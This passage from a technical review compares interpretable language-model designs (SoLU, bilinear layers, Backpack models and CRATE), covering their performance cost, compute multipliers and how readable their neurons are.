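| A | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| B | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.37, 0.37, 0) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
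| A and B | (4, 1, 1, 0) | (3.58, 0.04, 0.04, 0) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.60) |

After SoLU, feature B is only about a seventh as strong as feature A, so someone looking at the neurons could easily dismiss it as noise. When each feature is active alone, LayerNorm rescales the two vectors to the same length, and the following layers receive B at full strength. When both are active, B nearly vanishes. Elhage and colleagues suspect that features in SoLU models fall into roughly these two tiers, and that those spread across neurons have a large effect only when no neuron-aligned feature is active.

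The algebra makes the problem starker. The softmax divides every entry by the same total, and LayerNorm ignores any common factor, so the total cancels out:

LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x · exp(x))

A model that used x · exp(x) and never computed a softmax would give exactly the same predictions, because dividing by the total changes only the numbers that researchers look at. The exponential still matters because it exaggerates the difference between large and small inputs, which favours features that have a neuron to themselves.

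To check whether real neurons behave like this, the researchers compared text that activated them at many strengths, before and after LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed to have a clear meaning, more of the examples didn't fit that meaning after LayerNorm, especially examples that activated the neuron weakly.

The researchers then examined one neuron more systematically. It appeared to respond to the words "left" and "right", particularly in descriptions of body parts. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit this description. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after LayerNorm than before it, which is the pattern hidden features would produce. The paper calls the experiment informal, and it covered only one neuron. The sorting was also not blind, but the researchers thought the pattern was too striking to be a product of bias.

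### Removed or hidden?

Adding LayerNorm removed the performance penalty, and the models now predict text as well as standard ones, but it is much more doubtful that they do so without superposition. Elhage and colleagues treat the recovery as evidence that the models still use it, because performance fell when SoLU suppressed features spread across many neurons and returned once LayerNorm could restore them. They call this evidence circumstantial, which seems right, because LayerNorm may also have helped training in the ordinary way, as they had first hoped.

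The rating study doesn't settle the question, because raters saw activations from before the LayerNorm, where the spread-out features are smallest, and judged each neuron by its strongest examples, a measure the researchers later came to doubt. The strictest rater, who was less willing to overlook weak activations, saw a larger gain than the other two, from about 20% to about 60%. This is only limited evidence against these concerns, because SoLU had already shrunk the weak activations in the examples from its own models, leaving a strict rater less to object to.

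Whether SoLU is an improvement therefore depends on what a researcher wants to know. Elhage and colleagues think it is, because they can understand many more features. But it may be worse than a standard model for someone who wants to rule out that a model represents something. The remaining features are probably harder to study than they would be without SoLU, and a researcher who looked only at the SoLU activations might wrongly conclude that there were no others. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues likewise list SoLU's main limitation as the LayerNorm moving superposition instead of removing it.

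### Why a stricter design doesn't solve it

Anthropic also tried making the competition between neurons extreme. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because a feature can't be spread over several neurons if only one is on, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

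They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose a text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each determines the next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off.

- If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly. In the other three quarters of cases it has to guess among three tokens. The loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
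- If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The neuron with two meanings achieves a loss 0.13 nats lower, even without superposition, because a little information about every case reduces the loss more than full information about one case and little about the rest. Bricken and colleagues conclude that training to predict tokens will generally favour mixed neurons, and that changes to the architecture can't produce language models in which every neuron has a single meaning. They turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which are trained to minimise squared error and so don't necessarily have the same incentive.

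The argument is strong for a model that has too few neurons. If the toy model had four neurons, each feature could have its own and the loss would be zero, so the example doesn't rule out designs with vastly more neurons, most of them inactive. The argument is also about perfectly clean neurons, so it doesn't apply to SoLU's more modest aim of making a larger share of neurons readable.

### Bilinear layers

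More recent work on activation functions mostly aims to simplify the layer enough that researchers can work out from the weights exactly how its inputs combine, rather than to give each neuron one meaning.

Many current open models use a gated MLP called SwiGLU. It multiplies the stream vector x by two grids of weights, L and R, applies a smooth activation function called swish to the first result, and multiplies the two lists entry by entry (⊙). A third grid, D, brings the product back to the original length. A bilinear layer is the same thing without the swish:

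SwiGLU: D(swish(Lx) ⊙ Rx)
Bilinear: D(Lx ⊙ Rx)

Every output of a bilinear layer is a weighted sum of products of two input values. The weights are the same for every text, so researchers can calculate how strongly any two input features together affect any output without running the model. In a standard layer, the strength of that effect changes with the rest of the input.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used this to analyse a small model trained on simple stories. They found a feature that becomes active after words such as "not" and promotes words such as "good". It needs two things at once: a negation n, and a context b that would otherwise call for a negative word. A product does this naturally, because n × b is zero if either is missing. Their method splits such a product into a difference of squares:

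n × b = ¼(n + b)² − ¼(n − b)²

If only one of the two is present, the squares are equal and cancel. If both are present at strength 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. In the trained model, the two largest terms had almost equal weights with opposite signs, 0.62 and −0.66, consistent with the formula. Where the feature was strongly active, the two terms together had a correlation of 0.76 with its activity. The researchers say they picked this example because it worked well.

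The performance penalty is small. In models with about 30 million parameters trained on the same stories, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear layer and 1.321 for SwiGLU. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's loss with 6% less training. But bilinear layers ran faster, so at equal training time the gap narrowed to 1.337 for bilinear and 1.336 for SwiGLU. The researchers caution that a more efficient implementation could change the comparison.

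Riggs (2026) tested the idea at about 500 million parameters in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*. Swapping SwiGLU for a bilinear layer made almost no difference. Riggs also replaced the softmax in attention with a product, so that nearly the whole model can be analyzed in the same way. That version needed about 4% more data to reach a loss of 3.0 and had 10% more parameters. Allowing for other uncertainties, Riggs estimates that it performs between 15% worse and 10% better than a standard model. The bilinear versions did much worse in smaller models, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Riggs thinks the more likely reason is that others had tuned the training settings for standard models of that size, though it might instead be that bilinear versions improve with scale.

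*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) tries to close the remaining gap with an activation function that behaves like a product over a middle range and flattens out for large values. On simple stories, four-layer models had a loss of 1.9020 with the new function, 1.9042 with SwiGLU and 1.9065 with a bilinear layer. These differences are all under 0.005 nats and the models are small, so the results are weak evidence about which design is best. The new function also lacks the exactness that makes bilinear layers attractive, and the evidence that it stays interpretable comes from small image classifiers.

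The exactness lets researchers compare two networks using only their weights, which SoLU doesn't allow. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) derive a score that equals 1 only if two such networks compute the same function, up to a constant factor. In one test, they trained an image classifier to label any picture containing a small black diamond as a 9. Comparing outputs on ordinary pictures missed the change, but the score revealed it. Their test on language used a model with only two layers.

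Bilinear layers don't remove superposition, though. Pearce and colleagues still need a sparse autoencoder, which is approximate, to interpret the inputs and outputs of a layer in a deep model, and they can't guarantee that each pattern they extract has a single meaning. The design allows an exact description of how a layer turns one set of features into the next, but it doesn't identify those features. Few developers have adopted bilinear layers for interpretability. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) calls them an unconventional choice and instead approximates the MLPs of ordinary trained models with similar formulas.

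### The cost in common units

The converted figures in the table are for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. They are calculated with the scaling constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, on the assumption that each design needs as much computation per token as a standard model.

| Design | Loss gap at equal size (nats) | Size multiplier | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
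| SoLU alone | 0.05 to 0.10 (converted) | 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.4 to 2.1 (converted) |
| SoLU with LayerNorm | about 0.01 either way | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.95 to 1.05 (converted) |
| Bilinear MLP, 30 million parameters | 0.016 | no estimate | 1.06 by amount of training, 1.0 by time |
| Bilinear MLP and attention, 500 million parameters | no estimate | no estimate | 1.04, or 1.14 counting the extra parameters |

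The multipliers in the second row are for a model that uses the activations after LayerNorm, but the rise from 35% to 60% readable neurons applies to the activations before it. If the visible neurons need to account for most of what the model does, the performance loss from SoLU without the extra LayerNorm is probably the better estimate. The standard models in the comparison also lacked the extra LayerNorm, so if that step helps any model, the comparison understates how much performance SoLU loses. The bilinear figures come from small models, and none of these studies fitted a scaling law that would show whether the gap stays small in larger ones.

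## Backpack models and their fixed word-sense vectors

In most transformers, including those with bilinear layers, a word's effect on the prediction passes through many layers and depends on the surrounding text. In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) proposed the Backpack, a design that instead builds predictions from fixed word vectors.

### How a Backpack makes a prediction

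1. Every token in the vocabulary has k sense vectors, usually 16. Once training ends, they are the same in every text.
2. An ordinary transformer processes the text so far and computes a weight for each sense of each word in it. No weight is negative, and the weights for each sense number add up to 1 across the text.
3. The model multiplies each sense vector by its weight and adds the results into one output vector.
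4. The output layer turns that vector into token scores.

No nonlinear step comes between the sense vectors and the scores, so each score is a plain sum over the words j in the text and their senses ℓ:

score(w) = Σ weight(j, ℓ) × fixed score(j, ℓ, w)

The fixed score measures how strongly that sense promotes the candidate w, and it doesn't depend on the context. Suppose the text so far is "popular science", each word has only two senses, and the candidate is "fiction". With invented numbers, the sum could look like this:

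| Word and sense | Weight in this text | Fixed score for "fiction" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| science, sense 1 | 0.9 | 6 | 5.4 |
| science, sense 2 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| popular, sense 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| popular, sense 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The total is 5.7. Setting the weight in the top row to zero would lower it to exactly 0.3, which can be calculated without running the model again. Sun and Hewitt (2023), in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, point out that because no weight is negative, context can change how much a sense contributes but not what it means.

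Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, checked this on their own Backpacks. At 300 places in the text, they removed the ten largest contributions one at a time, and the score changed by the predicted amount each time. Removing all ten together lowered the target token's log-probability by 3.5 nats, while removing ten random contributions barely changed it. Keeping only the top ten still lowered it by 1.4 nats, so a short list of contributions is a good summary but not a full explanation. After 512 tokens, each score has 8,192 contributions.

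It is still hard to tell why a sense receives a particular weight, even though the weight itself is visible, such as 0.9 for sense 1 of "science". In the largest Backpack of the 2023 paper, a transformer with 124 million of the model's 170 million parameters computes the weights, and it is as hard to interpret as any other transformer.

Each sense of a word gives a score to all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, rather than representing a dictionary meaning. One sense of "science" promotes "fiction" and "denial", another "replication" and "citation", and a third "settled". These examples include only the highest-scoring tokens. Senses with the same number often play similar roles for different words. Sense 14 of "build", for example, promotes "bridges" and "wall", and sense 14 of "appreciate" promotes "nuance" and "beauty". Hewitt and colleagues don't call Backpacks inherently interpretable,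 and they believe no architecture is.

### Results against smaller transformers

Hewitt and colleagues trained three Backpacks and three transformers on 52 billion tokens of web text, making about five passes over the same collection. Each Backpack contains a transformer with the same layout as its baseline and adds sense vectors.

| Parameters, Backpack / transformer | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | BLiMP accuracy |
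|---|---|---|---|
| 40M / 30M | 31.5 / 34.4 | 24.7% / 21.3% | 75.6% / 77.8% |
| 100M / 70M | 23.5 / 24.5 | 31.6% / 29.7% | 76.2% / 80.4% |
| 170M / 124M | 20.1 / 20.2 | 37.5% / 34.9% | 76.3% / 81.9% |

The Backpacks did better on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage using information from much earlier in the text. They did worse on BLiMP, which tests grammar by checking whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a faulty one. The gap on BLiMP widened from 2.2 to 4.2 to 5.6 points because the Backpacks hardly improved with size. Skianis and colleagues also found a small weakness in grammar. A simple classifier identified parts of speech about 1.5 points less accurately from a Backpack's output vectors than from a transformer's, and this gap was about the same at 70 and 350 million parameters.

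Backpacks also took longer to converge. Sun and Hewitt had trouble keeping training stable, which they blame on the lack of a normalisation step after the weighted sum. Adding one would probably help, but it would make the output nonlinear and the contributions inexact.

Backpacks perform much better with more senses per word. On a shorter training schedule, models with 1, 4, 16 and 64 senses reached perplexities of 38.6, 29.3, 26.0 and 24.1. Going from 16 to 64 senses added about 20 million parameters and reduced the loss by 0.08 nats, roughly the reduction a transformer would get from the same number of extra parameters. In an earlier student project, *Nano Backpack Language Model on Chinese Characters*, Sun also got better results with 64 senses than with 16, but training took five days instead of two and a half.

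### The gap at equal size

The 2023 paper's headline result is that its largest Backpack matches a transformer the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). Hewitt and colleagues say openly that the Backpack is larger. It has 37% more parameters, and a transformer with that many would have a lower loss, so the result is not parity between the two architectures, though it is easy to mistake for it.

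The three transformers allow a rough estimate of how much lower. Assume that between neighbouring sizes, the loss falls in a straight line against the logarithm of the parameter count. The transformers with 70 and 124 million parameters have losses of 3.199 and 3.006 nats. On the logarithmic scale, 100 million is 62% of the way between them:

3.199 − 0.62 × (3.199 − 3.006) ≈ 3.08

The 100-million-parameter Backpack has a loss of 3.16, which is 0.08 nats higher. For the largest Backpack, the line has to extend beyond the largest transformer.

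| Backpack | Its loss | Estimated transformer loss at equal size | Gap, all parameters (nats) | Gap, leaving out embeddings (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40M | 3.45 | 3.42 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 100M | 3.16 | 3.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 170M | 3.00 | 2.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The gap seems to grow with size when all parameters are counted, but that may be an artefact of including the embedding table, which holds about 64% of the smallest transformer's parameters and 31% of the largest one's. The 40-million-parameter Backpack is only a third larger than its baseline overall but has about twice as many parameters outside the table. When only parameters outside the table are counted, the gap is about 0.10 nats at every size. Neither way of counting is clearly right, so these models can't show whether the gap grows with size.

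The estimate is also weak because it relies on only three baselines, one training run per model and rounded parameter counts. Nobody tuned the training settings for either design, and since Backpacks converge more slowly, longer training might narrow the gap.

Direct comparisons suggest that the estimate is, if anything, too low. Skianis and colleagues trained a Backpack and a transformer, each with about 70 million parameters, on Wikipedia text and got perplexities of 24.60 and 21.09, a gap of 0.15 nats. At 350 million parameters, on web text, the perplexities were 20.48 and 18.02, a gap of 0.13 nats. Because the text and training length also changed, these two results don't show a trend with size either. In Chinese, Sun and Hewitt's 134-million-parameter Backpack did slightly worse than a smaller, 104-million-parameter transformer, with perplexities of 9.18 and 8.87. Their 27-million-parameter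 Backpack did slightly better than an 18-million-parameter transformer.

### Where the loss comes from

Gao and colleagues warn in their survey of built-in interpretability that adding up fixed vectors may limit what a Backpack can express when senses interact in nonlinear ways. Skianis and colleagues tested this at 70 million parameters by adding a nonlinear network after the sum. The change reduced the loss by only 0.03 nats, and it made the contributions inexact, with the predicted effect of removing one typically off by nearly half.

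Most of the penalty seems to come from the parameters that the sense vectors take up. At equal size, the Backpack had room for only 8 transformer layers, compared with 14 in the standard model. A standard model with 8 layers and no sense vectors had a perplexity of 23.38, so the missing layers account for about 0.10 of the 0.15-nat penalty.

The ban on negative weights accounts for most of the rest. When "bank" appears in a text about finance, the original design can ignore the sense that promotes "river", but it can't use that sense to make "river" less likely. Skianis and colleagues compute each set of weights as one softmax minus a multiple of another, so weights can be negative. In their example, the river sense of "bank" gets a weight of −0.50 in a financial context. The contributions stay exact, and the gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.11 nats at 70 million parameters and from 0.13 to 0.10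 at 350 million, but training throughput falls by 12–16%. Negative weights mattered at least as much after unambiguous words as after ambiguous ones.

### What the sense vectors allow

The fixed senses let researchers change a word's influence in every text at once. Hewitt and colleagues steered a Backpack towards a topic by increasing the weights of senses that promote related words. A classifier found the intended topic in 24% of the resulting texts, up from 7% without steering. PPLM, an older and much slower method for transformers, reached the same rate, but its text was less similar to human writing. It scored 0.81 on MAUVE, a measure of that similarity where 1 is best, while the Backpack scored 0.90.

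*Backpack Language Models* also reports that sense 10 of many profession words, such as "nurse" and "CEO", carried a gender stereotype. Its measure of bias is the larger of the probabilities of "he" and "she" divided by the smaller, so 1 means no bias. Removing sense 10 lowered the Backpack's average ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and choosing how much to remove for each profession lowered it to 2.16. A comparable edit to the transformer's word embeddings only lowered its ratio from 7.02 to 6.72. The test used short prompts with one profession each, and it is not known why the Backpack was less biased before the edits.

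In Chinese, removing one sense from the character 兵 ("arms") reduced the gender bias of the word for "soldier" from 58 to 21. Removing another sense worked well for "police" but didn't help with other words, and Sun and Hewitt suspect that gender information may be spread over several senses.

### Larger Backpacks and later uses

Hewitt and colleagues lacked the resources to train larger models and left open whether the design would work at larger sizes. Stanford CRFM, a research centre, then trained a Backpack with 1.4 billion parameters, *levanter-backpack-1b* (2023). The *Model Card for Levanter-Backpack-1.4B* shows a loss curve but gives no test results and no transformer for comparison, so it only partly answers the question. The largest Backpack with a matched baseline is therefore the 350-million-parameter model from 2026.

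Converting an existing transformer into a large Backpack would take less compute than training one from scratch, but it has worked badly so far. *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) reports that converting a model with 360 million parameters raised its perplexity from 25 to between 196 and 357. Placing the senses beside the model's normal output preserved its performance, but the senses no longer accounted for the whole prediction.

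Most other work uses small Backpacks for specific purposes. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) adapts an English Backpack to four other languages, and *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (2025) applies the design to document ranking.

In exchange for some performance, a Backpack offers sense vectors that can be edited to correct its errors. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) corrects the 170-million-parameter Backpack with single examples, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", adjusting about ten of the model's roughly 800,000 sense vectors for each example. With overall loss allowed to rise by at most 0.001%, these edits raised success rates on more complex text by an average of 4.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for retraining all of the Backpack's weights.

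They then transferred the corrections to GPT-J, a standard model 35 times larger, by adding the difference between the edited and unedited Backpacks' scores to GPT-J's own. Under the same strict limit, this improved success rates by 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for the best method that retrained GPT-J directly. When the loss was allowed to rise by up to 0.1%, direct retraining did better, improving success rates by 11.5 points compared with 8.3 for the transferred corrections. This approach makes a small Backpack useful without accepting its worse predictions, but it doesn't make GPT-J easier to interpret.

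### The cost in common units

The 170-million-parameter Backpack took about 1.4 times as long to process text as the transformer inside it. Both reached the same loss from the same amount of training text. If training slows down by the same factor, the Backpack's compute multiplier is about 1.4. The other converted compute figures use the 6PD rule, and the converted size multipliers use Besiroglu and colleagues' constants.

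| Model | Loss gap at equal size (nats) | Size multiplier | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Backpack, 170M | 0.10 (rough estimate) | 0.74 (rough estimate) | 1.4 by running time |
| Original Backpack, 70M | 0.15 | below 0.73 | above 1.3 (converted) |
| Backpack with negative weights, 70M | 0.11 | about 0.7 | about 1.4 (converted) |
| Original Backpack, 350M | 0.13 | 0.5 (converted) | no estimate |
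| Backpack with negative weights, 350M | 0.10 | 0.6 (converted) | no estimate |

The size multipliers may overstate the compute needed to run a trained Backpack, because its sense vectors can be stored in a lookup table instead of being computed each time. The loss gap may not fully reflect how much worse Backpacks do on BLiMP's grammar tests.

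## White-box transformers derived from a mathematical objective

A Backpack makes the last step of a prediction readable, but an ordinary transformer still computes the weights on its senses. CRATE (Coding Rate Transformer) changes the transformer layers themselves. In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) start from a formula that scores internal representations and design each layer as a small step towards a better score. They call such a model "white-box" because the purpose of every layer is known before training.

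### The objective

The formula is called sparse rate reduction. It scores the vectors that represent the tokens of a text at a given layer. If Z is a grid with one column per token, the aim is to maximise

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

- R(Z) is roughly how much information it takes to record all the vectors to a fixed precision. It is large when they spread out in many directions, so maximising it keeps the vectors from collapsing together.
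- Rᶜ(Z) is how much information it takes to record the vectors' projections onto K subspaces with only a few dimensions each. It is small when the vectors fit those subspaces compactly.
- ‖Z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries, and λ sets the penalty for each one.

Both information terms use the same kind of formula. Uₖ is a grid whose columns span subspace k, and α and β are constants that depend on the precision and the number of tokens and dimensions:

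R(Z) = ½ log det(I + αZZᵀ)
Rᶜ(Z) = the sum over k of ½ log det(I + β(UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ))

A small example with two tokens in two dimensions shows what each term contributes. The subspaces are the two axes, and α = 10, β = 5 and λ = 0.1.

| Token vectors | R | Rᶜ | Nonzero entries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1.52 | 1.20 | 2 | 0.12 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 2.40 | 1.79 | 4 | 0.21 |
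| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2.40 | 1.79 | 2 | 0.41 |

The information terms give the last two layouts the same score, which is better than the score for the first, where the tokens are identical. The sparsity penalty is lower for the layout in which each token uses a single axis. This penalty is the part of the objective that should help readability, since it pushes features to line up with individual entries.

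### From the objective to a layer

Finding the best Z directly would take too much computation. Each CRATE layer instead takes one approximate optimization step, first lowering Rᶜ and then optimizing the other two terms. This is an example of unrolled optimization, in which each layer of a network carries out one iteration of an algorithm.

The step that lowers Rᶜ turns out to look like attention. The gradient of Rᶜ is

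β × the sum over k of Uₖ(UₖᵀZ)(I + βGₖ)⁻¹, where Gₖ = (UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ)

Gₖ is a table of how similar each pair of tokens is within subspace k. The matrix inverse is expensive, so Yu and colleagues replace it with the approximation I − βGₖ. A step against the gradient then adds to each token a mixture of the tokens that resemble it, weighted by similarity. Passing the similarities through a softmax gives one attention head:

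CRATE: (UₖᵀZ) softmax((UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ))
Standard: (VₖᵀZ) softmax((KₖᵀZ)ᵀ(QₖᵀZ))

A standard attention head has three learned matrices. The query and key matrices (Q and K) determine how much weight each token gets, and the value matrix (V) determines what information is mixed in. CRATE uses a single matrix, Uₖ, for all three. This saves parameters but makes the similarity scores symmetric. Unlike a standard head, a CRATE head can't give a verb a high score for its subject without giving the subject a high score for the verb.

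The second step replaces the MLP with sparse coding, which rebuilds each token's vector from a few entries of a learned dictionary D. The model looks for a list of non-negative strengths A that makes ½‖Z − DA‖² + λ‖A‖₁ small, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the strengths. It does so with the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), which repeats this update:

new A = ReLU(A + ηDᵀ(Z − DA) − ηλ)

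The update compares the current reconstruction DA with the target Z, raises the strengths of dictionary entries that match what is missing, subtracts a small amount from every strength, and sets negative results to zero. The strengths in A are CRATE's neurons.

The earlier example of three features in two neurons shows why this could help. When "French" and "dog" were both active at full strength, simple multiplication gave 0.5 for each. With the three feature directions as the dictionary, η = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, ISTA gives 0.2 after one step and 0.35 after two, and eventually settles at 0.8, so repeated steps undo much of the interference. Bai and Ma, who built the main CRATE language model, set η to 0.1 and stop after two steps to save computation. In this example, that would reach only 0.08, although training can compensate by lengthening the dictionary vectors.

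### A known purpose is not a readable neuron

Yu and colleagues call a layer white-box if its structure can be understood as a step that approximately improves a stated objective. A layer can meet this definition without anyone knowing what a particular neuron represents, because the subspaces and dictionaries come from ordinary training on next-token prediction and nobody chooses their meanings. Similarly, someone can know exactly how a file compression program works without knowing what is in the file.

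Even the stated purpose holds only approximately. Yu and colleagues simplified the gradient and inserted a softmax. They also used a learned matrix to combine the heads, because this made training much faster. Their derivation of the sparse-coding step assumes that the dictionary's directions are nearly at right angles. Bai and Ma's larger models have 3,072 directions in 768 dimensions, so at most 768 of them can be exactly at right angles to one another.

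*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook that covers CRATE, reports that each layer of the trained models consistently lowers both the compression and the sparsity measure, as the derivation intends. The language results are less clear. Bai and Ma found that early in training, each layer's activations were sparser than the previous layer's, but this trend faded with further training. They suggest the model may have become too specialised for predicting tokens.

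CRATE's neurons were also active more often than GPT-2's, even though CRATE is designed to be sparse. Bai and Ma argue that the two aren't comparable. GPT-2's MLP only adds to the residual stream, whereas CRATE's layer outputs only DA, so its neurons have to represent the whole token. That explanation is fair, but it means the objective's sparsity term doesn't guarantee fewer active neurons than in a standard model.

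### How much worse CRATE predicts text

The first CRATE language model, from Yu and colleagues, had 60 million parameters and a loss of 3.37 nats, compared with 2.85 for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. The textbook adds a fairer comparison with a 64-million-parameter GPT-2 model, which had a loss of 3.04. Extrapolating from the two GPT-2 models to 60 million parameters attributes about 0.2 nats of the original 0.52-nat gap to size and leaves a gap of about 0.31 nats, which is large.

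Bai and Ma gave CRATE a dictionary four times as wide, to match the number of neurons in GPT-2. They trained models with 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 layers on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, using 160 billion tokens for the largest and 100 billion for the others. For the smallest models they report exact losses:

| Layers | Parameters, CRATE / GPT-2 | Loss, CRATE / GPT-2 | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
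| 1 | 6.54M / 6.64M | 4.06 / 3.83 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 6.64M / 6.83M | 3.55 / 3.23 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 6.74M / 7.03M | 3.46 / 3.11 | 0.35 |

About 6.4 million parameters in every model belong to the embedding table. Outside the table, CRATE has only half as many parameters as GPT-2 because it reuses its grids, so the difference in size could explain much more of the gap than the nearly equal totals suggest. The two-layer CRATE has the same number of parameters as the one-layer GPT-2, and its loss is 0.28 nats lower. The three-layer CRATE is between the one-layer and two-layer GPT-2 models in size, and its loss is slightly below the midpoint of their losses.

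However, these matches favour CRATE because it gets more layers for the same number of parameters. Going from one layer to two improves GPT-2 by 0.60 nats, while a third layer adds only 0.12, so depth probably matters more here than parameter count. The tiny models can't show whether CRATE is worse at equal size.

At 12 layers, CRATE's loss is 2.29, which Bai and Ma describe as close to GPT-2's but worse. They plot GPT-2's loss but don't give its value. GPT-2's extra parameters (123.6 million against 81.2 million) would alone explain a gap of about 0.11 nats. CRATE was still improving when training ended, while GPT-2 had nearly levelled off, so longer training might narrow the gap.

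CRATE needs more computation than its parameter count suggests. In Bai and Ma's published code, each sparse-coding block multiplies by the dictionary five times, while a GPT-2 MLP needs two multiplications of the same size. With attention and the output layer included, the 12-layer CRATE does about 1.5 times as much computation per token as the 12-layer GPT-2, despite having a third fewer parameters. One of the five multiplications repeats an earlier one, and removing it would lower the ratio to about 1.3.

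### What the readability scores show

Bai and Ma's automated readability scores are correlations between predicted and real activations, multiplied by 100 and averaged over layers. Each cell shows CRATE's score, then GPT-2's.

| Layers | Strong and random passages | Random passages only | Short passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.05 / 4.2 | 6.95 / 1.95 | 11.35 / 10.2 |
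| 3 | 9.1 / 3.57 | 8.43 / 1.37 | 11.23 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 7.96 / 5.4 | 6.36 / 3.14 | 10.4 / 8.52 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.34 | 5.12 / 2.67 | 8.88 / 8.65 |

CRATE is clearly less readable at one layer but more readable at every larger size. Its lead shrinks on all three measures between three and 12 layers, and almost disappears on two. At 12 layers, its lead of 0.46 on strong and random passages is small compared with the variation between layers within each model (standard deviation of about 3).

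The paper's headline improvement of up to 103% comes from random passages at six layers. The relative improvements at two and three layers are much larger, partly because GPT-2's scores there are close to zero.

All the scores are low. A score of 6.8 is a correlation of 0.068, so the typical explanation barely predicts when a neuron is active. Some neurons score much higher, including one in the three-layer CRATE that scored 44. The examples that activate it most strongly all contain the word "overexpression" in biology papers.

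The result also depends on which model makes the predictions. Bai and Ma used a 7-billion-parameter model for most scores and repeated some with a 70-billion-parameter model. With the larger model, CRATE's lead fell from about 3.4 points to 0.2 at two layers and from 4.6 to 1.6 at three layers. At six layers, CRATE still led, 8.3 to 5.6. The averages for six and twelve layers leave out the last layer, where CRATE did worse than GPT-2 in the six-layer comparison. Including it would reduce the six-layer lead but not remove it.

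A further test suggests that CRATE's neurons still mix meanings. Sparse autoencoder features extracted from the three-layer CRATE scored an average of 16.4 on short passages, compared with 11.2 for its own neurons. However, short passages favour rarely active features, and the neurons scored higher than the autoencoder features on the longer passages.

### Is CRATE readable only because it is worse?

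A weaker model may represent simpler things, which would make its neurons easier to explain even if its design didn't help. Bai and Ma try to rule out this explanation in several ways.

The comparison of the half-trained and finished CRATE models gives only weak evidence. The finished model predicts text better and scored just 0.2 points higher on readability. In Bai and Ma's layer-by-layer scores, a single layer produced about half of that rise, and four of the eleven layers became less readable.

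The two-layer CRATE has both a lower loss and higher readability than the one-layer CRATE. In GPT-2, a standard transformer, adding a second layer lowered the loss from 3.83 to 3.23 but reduced the readability score on strong and random passages from 8.8 to 4.2. The one-layer GPT-2 is also more readable than the two-layer CRATE on all three measures, despite predicting text worse.

The check on parameter counts is more convincing. The 12-layer CRATE scored higher than the 6-layer GPT-2, which has almost the same number of parameters, by 1.4, 2.0 and 0.4 points on the three measures. CRATE is therefore unlikely to score well simply because it is smaller, but this comparison doesn't control for loss. A direct test would stop GPT-2's training when it reached CRATE's loss and score it there. The checks show that lower performance doesn't always raise the scores, but it may still have contributed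 to CRATE's lead.

### Scaling in vision, and later language models

The evidence that CRATE can scale comes from images. On ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark, more than tripling the original design's parameters raised accuracy only from 70.8% to 71.3%. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, traced the problem to the sparse-coding block. In a version called CRATE-α, they widened the block's dictionary, stopped requiring the block to use the same dictionary throughout, and added a skip connection, which carries the block's input past it unchanged.

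Together, the changes raised accuracy by about 8 points under the same training setup. CRATE-α reached 83.2% at Base size and 85.1% at Large. A standard vision transformer of Base size scored 84.0%, but CRATE-α used smaller image patches, which require more computation, so the two Base-size results aren't directly comparable.

Yang and colleagues argue that CRATE-α keeps the mathematical interpretation, and its representations separated objects in images better as the models grew. All three changes also make the block more like an ordinary MLP, which is wide and has two separate weight matrices and a skip connection. Much of the original performance penalty may therefore have come from the derivation's restrictions. This evidence comes from image models. Bai and Ma's language model has the wider dictionary but not the other two changes, so nobody knows whether those would help it predict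 text or make its neurons harder to interpret.

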